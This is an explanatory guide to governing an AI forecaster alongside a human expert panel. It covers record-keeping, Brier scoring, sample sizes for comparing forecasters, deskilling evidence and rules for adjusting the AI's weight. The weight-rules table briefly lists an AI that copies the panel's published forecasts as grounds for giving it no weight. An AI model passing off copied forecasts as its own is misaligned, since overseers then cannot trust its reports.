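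A panel can be useful even if its forecast gets no weight. Harford argues that forecasting brings experts and decision-makers together to think in a structured way, and he cites research by Tetlock, Mellers and Arkes which found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. Panellists also write the questions and catch factual errors. None of these benefits depends on including a less accurate panel forecast in the combined forecast. If the AI has clearly been more accurate on a type of question, an honest report gives the AI's forecast first, with the panel's forecast and its reasons for disagreeing beside it.

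The rules on responsibility allow this. ODNI's directive requires that staff be able to reject an AI's finding when appropriate, but it doesn't require them to change the finding, and they remain accountable if they accept it. Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official who spoke at the same session as Tetlock, wanted to use prediction up to the point of decision, with "meaningful human judgment and human responsibility before deployment decisions are made". Even if the AI's forecast of 0.40 were exactly right, the minister would still have to decide how much danger to her aid workers is acceptable for the sake of the people they feed.

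## Reviewing the arrangement over time

When the ceasefire question closes on 30 June, the organiser can score every forecast made on it. One question provides almost no evidence of who forecasts better, so a review needs complete records of many questions, along with some checks that don't depend on outcomes.

### What to record for every question

| Entry | Ceasefire example |
|---|---|
| Question | Exact wording, closing date and the source that settles it |
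| Independent forecasts | Eight probabilities averaging 0.675, with times, reasons and any chatbot use |
| AI forecast | 0.40, with the model version, tools, instructions, number of runs and pages read |
| Combined forecast | 0.583, with the AI's weight and the date the organiser chose it |
| Revised forecasts | Average of 0.66 after the AI's evidence and 0.64 after its number |
| Outcome | Held or collapsed, with the bulletin that settled it |

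The AI entry needs the most detail because a model's name alone doesn't identify the forecaster. Two systems built on the same model can give different probabilities if their search tools or instructions differ. Researchers don't always report these details. Xu and colleagues cite an audit of 12 benchmark papers, some of which didn't describe the software around the model.

Reviewers also need to know that nobody edited a forecast after the event. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a way to check this. The forecaster adds a random password to the file of forecasts, runs both through a standard program that turns them into a short code, and puts only the code on record. Later the forecaster hands over the file and password, and anyone can rerun the program to check that the code matches. Changing one digit of a forecast would change the code, and the password stops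 people from finding the forecast by trying every probability. Foresight Arena stores its codes on a blockchain, but a ministry could send them to its auditor instead.

With these records, the organiser can score each forecast separately.

| Forecast | Brier score if the ceasefire holds | Brier score if it collapses |
|---|---|---|
| Panel, independent (0.675) | 0.106 | 0.456 |
| AI (0.40) | 0.360 | 0.160 |
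| Combined (0.583) | 0.174 | 0.340 |
| Panel, revised (0.6375) | 0.131 | 0.406 |

On any single yes-or-no question, the combined forecast scores between the panel and the AI. It can beat both only on average, over a set of questions where the panel is closer on some and the AI is closer on others. The difference between the combined forecast's average score and the panel's average measures what the AI adds, and its difference from the AI's average measures what the panel adds.

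### Why the panel's own record settles little

To compare two forecasters, the organiser subtracts one's squared error from the other's on each question and averages these paired differences. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when there is none,

questions needed = (2.8 × standard deviation of the paired differences ÷ gap to detect)²

The table uses a standard deviation of 0.10 and a panel that resolves five questions a month.

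| Gap in Brier score | Questions needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 196 | About 3 years |
| 0.01 | 784 | 13 years |
| 0.005 | 3,136 | 52 years |

The bottom row matters because, in the earlier example where the AI helped most, adding it at equal weight produced a gain of 0.005.

The standard deviation of 0.10 is reasonable for two forecasters whose probabilities are typically about 0.1 apart. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, shows that the standard deviation can't exceed the typical gap between their probabilities. Comparing forecasters whose probabilities are further apart takes more questions. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov assume a typical gap of 0.15 and calculate that detecting a difference of 0.02 takes 348 questions and detecting 0.01 takes 1,392, even with a more lenient one-sided test.

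It's safer for a ministry to give each panellist her scores privately than to rank the panel or drop the lowest scorer each year, because competition would give panellists an incentive to submit probabilities they don't believe. MacKay, a mathematician, won his department's 2010 World Cup forecasting contest by 0.002 over 64 matches, and concludes that he was probably lucky. With a few games to go, he had protected his lead by submitting more cautious probabilities than he believed. They turned out to be almost exactly the bookmakers' odds, which the colleague in second place had been copying throughout. A panellist in the lead could protect her position in the same way by copying the AI.

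Checking the scores every month and stopping as soon as the gap looks significant makes false alarms more likely. With ten evenly spaced checks at the 5 percent level, two equally good forecasters would appear to differ about 19 percent of the time. Choe and Ramdas (*Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, 2021) developed a range for the average gap that stays valid however often someone checks and whenever they stop. They applied it to forecasts of 25,165 baseball games by the website FiveThirtyEight and by Las Vegas bookmakers. The bookmakers were better, but it took about 10,000 games for the range to exclude a tie.

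A ministry therefore has to take most of its evidence about accuracy from tournaments. Even the IARPA tournament that the Good Judgment Project won closed only 498 questions in four seasons, too few to detect a gap of 0.01 reliably. ForecastBench grows much faster. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) tested a system on 23,150 resolved entries from about a year of ForecastBench questions. Many of these entries repeat the same question at different dates, so they provide less independent evidence than the total suggests.

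The panel's record is still useful for detecting a badly inaccurate AI forecaster. If the panel's probabilities are correct and the AI's are typically off by 0.4, the AI's Brier score will be worse by 0.16, and about 50 questions are enough to show the difference.

### Judging the reasoning as well as the result

Reviewers can assess how panellists reason before outcomes are known. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to score the written reasons for 55,463 forecasts from the IARPA tournament on sixty patterns, such as using past frequencies or oversimplifying. The combined score correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of a single forecast and at 0.51 with a forecaster's accuracy over a season. Where the researchers could compare the two, it predicted accuracy better than human raters, who favoured long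 explanations although length had almost no relation to accuracy.

A correlation of 0.19 is too weak to justify discounting any one forecast because of the score given to its written reasons. Over a season, the scores could help staff decide which panellists need support, because they were better at identifying weak forecasters than the best ones. A forecaster's accuracy the previous year was a better guide than the scores, where it was available. If panellists have a chatbot write their reasons, the scores will measure the chatbot's reasoning.

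Reviews should still consider outcomes. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability for ten months and found long-term benefits from holding people responsible for outcomes.

### Measuring lost independence without outcomes

The forecasts alone are enough to calculate three measures: the average weight of advice, the change in the panellists' spread between rounds, and the number of final forecasts that match the AI's. The table shows them for the ceasefire panel after its discussion, in which two of the eight panellists lowered their forecasts by 0.15, and for the two hypothetical panels described earlier.

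| Measure | Ceasefire panel after discussion | Everyone moves halfway | Four adopt the AI's 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average weight of advice | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Standard deviation, before and after | 0.090 and 0.093 | 0.090 and 0.045 | 0.090 and 0.160 |
| Final forecasts equal to the AI's | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

The organiser needs all three measures, because the average weight is the same for both hypothetical panels and a count of exact matches misses the compromise. The ceasefire panel shows little sign of dependence, since most members didn't change their forecasts and the spread grew slightly.

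The weight of advice is unreliable when a panellist's first forecast is close to the AI's. Someone who moves from 0.42 to 0.45 after seeing the AI's forecast of 0.40 gets a weight of −1.5, which would distort the panel's average. The organiser can exclude anyone who started within 0.05 of the AI's forecast and report how many were excluded.

These figures describe the second round, when panellists can respond to the AI. It would be more worrying if their independent forecasts moved towards the AI's over several months, although that can also have a harmless explanation. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro estimates that detecting an influence as small as the one he observed would take about 500 questions, so a panel should treat a shrinking gap as a reason to ask its members how they work rather than as proof of influence.

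### Do people lose skill after working with AI?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a Polish study of experienced doctors who began routinely using an AI that points out possible growths. In the colonoscopies they did without the AI, the share in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

The study wasn't randomised, and the fall has other possible explanations. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, that the study covered only nineteen doctors, and that other measures of their performance didn't fall significantly. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived, so a heavier workload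 may have caused the decline.

A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. The table shows the share of procedures in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
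|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a 95 percent interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish decline is equivalent to an odds ratio of about 0.73, just outside that interval, although the two studies counted different things. The Norwegian result is reassuring, but the AI hadn't helped the experienced doctors, so they may never have relied on it.

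Randomised experiments give clearer evidence of harm, but over minutes rather than months. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems, let some of them use an AI assistant, then removed it without warning. In the better controlled of their two fraction experiments, people who had used the AI solved 71 percent of the last three problems, while people who had worked alone solved 77 percent. The drop came mainly from people who said they had asked the AI for answers. They solved 65 percent, compared with 76 percent for those who had asked for hints. People chose how to use the AI, so this difference may partly reflect existing differences between the two groups.

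*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People who spent more time working on their own before asking for help improved more, while the number of requests made little difference once the researchers controlled for that effort. Scores with the AI also overestimated how well people did later without it. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who did better with AI tended to do worse without it, yet the AI group rated their unaided success more highly than people who had never had help rated theirs. Panellists' own ratings of their skill are therefore weak evidence that they have kept it.

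None of these studies measured forecasting. Weather forecasting is the closest profession with a long history of automation. In *Operational forecasting using automated guidance*, Snellman worried that relying too much on computer guidance would destroy the meteorologist's contribution, but he did not measure such a loss.

The finding most likely to apply to expert panels is that people keep skills they practise. A panellist who consults the AI before thinking about a ceasefire practises less than one who must first record a forecast and reasons. Forecasters could also lose skill without noticing, because they get feedback months later, while someone solving fractions sees the right answer at once. A panellist's knowledge of a region might fade more slowly than her habit of estimating probabilities, but nobody has tested this.

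### Keeping the panel in practice

Panellists who know that an AI forecast is coming may put less effort into their own. To test this, the organiser can announce that panellists will not be shown an AI forecast at any stage for some questions, perhaps one in five. The organiser can then compare the number of sources panellists cite and the reasons they give on these questions with those on the rest. Staff should still run the AI on the questions without a shown forecast and seal the results for later scoring. The test should exclude questions on which a major decision depends.

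Randomly withholding the AI's forecast on some questions tests how much seeing it affects the panellists' revisions. After they have recorded independent forecasts, a random draw decides whether they will see the AI's forecast before revising. When it is withheld, they discuss and revise without it, which shows how much they would have changed their forecasts anyway. The minister's combined forecast doesn't suffer, because the calculation still includes the AI's forecast. The main drawback is that panellists can't check the AI's facts on the withheld questions, so another member of staff should do it.

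Replacing two of the eight members each year brings in people who haven't worked with the AI. If the longer-serving members' independent forecasts are consistently closer to the AI's than the newcomers' are, the longer-serving members may have learned to think like it, or they may just be better forecasters. The panel also loses expertise when members leave, so if only three people in the country know the militia well, those people could stay longer.

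Training may not prevent people from relying too heavily on AI. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews an experiment in which wrong AI advice misled even doctors who had been trained to use AI critically, and recommends directly measuring how well people perform without AI. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that feedback on how people were using an assistant led them to delegate less work to it, but it remained difficult to get them to perform better afterward than people who had never had access to AI.

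### Retesting when the AI or the panel changes

Staff should treat a new version of the AI as a new forecaster, even if the supplier keeps the name. The contract should require notice of changes and a period in which both versions run, so that staff can put every open question to both and compare the answers without waiting for outcomes. If the answers rarely differ by more than 0.02, the old version's record is still a fair guide. If they typically differ by 0.10, the old record is a poor guide to the new version, and staff should repeat the tests they ran before adopting the system.

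A panel's need for AI assistance can also change over time. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), fact-checkers working without help improved from 75.1 to 82.7 percent accuracy with experience, and the AI assistance that had worked best for them earlier no longer gave a significant benefit. An organiser who found that showing the AI's evidence helped a new panel should check whether it still does after a year or two.

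### Why not to plant wrong forecasts

If an organiser shows the panel a false AI forecast, say 0.90 instead of 0.40, to see who copies it, a panellist who believes it may repeat it to a colleague in the ministry or use it when she judges the next question. Airports test their staff in a similar way by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans, but the screener learns within seconds that the image was false, and the test doesn't affect who boards a plane.

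Once panellists learned about the test, they would have reason to doubt every AI forecast, and their later weights of advice would partly reflect that suspicion. A panellist who moved towards 0.90 also wouldn't necessarily have made a mistake, since she would have been trusting a source with a good record.

The organiser can learn most of the same things without deceiving the panel. Withholding AI forecasts at random measures the AI's influence, and real mistakes, such as a misread date, show whether panellists catch errors. Staff can also run an announced exercise on invented questions, with some forecasts wrong, as long as panellists know that none of it will reach the minister.

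### When to change the AI's weight

The organiser should review the AI's weight on fixed dates, perhaps twice a year, using rules written in advance. These thresholds are proposals for a panel that counts the AI as one, four or eight people, and no study has tested them.

| Decision | Condition |
|---|---|
| More weight, one step up | Tournaments put the current version level with top human forecasters on similar questions, and it has scored no worse than the panel over at least 50 of the panel's own |
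| Less weight, one step down | A new version typically differs from the old one by 0.10 or more, or several panellists have been consulting the same model before forecasting |
| No weight until staff fix the problem | The AI trails the panel by more than 0.10 over 50 questions, copies the panel's published forecasts, or comes from a supplier that withholds logs or bets on the questions |

The condition for giving the AI more weight relies mainly on forecasting tournaments. Removing the AI doesn't require statistical proof when the problem is a supplier's conduct, because the forecast can no longer be trusted even if its past scores are good.

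The panel's weight in the combined forecast also needs a rule. If the AI has been clearly better on routine questions, such as weekly death counts, the panel's weight on those questions can fall to zero, as long as panellists keep forecasting a random sample of them.

A new weight should apply only to questions that open after the review, for the same reason that the organiser fixes the first weight before seeing any forecasts.
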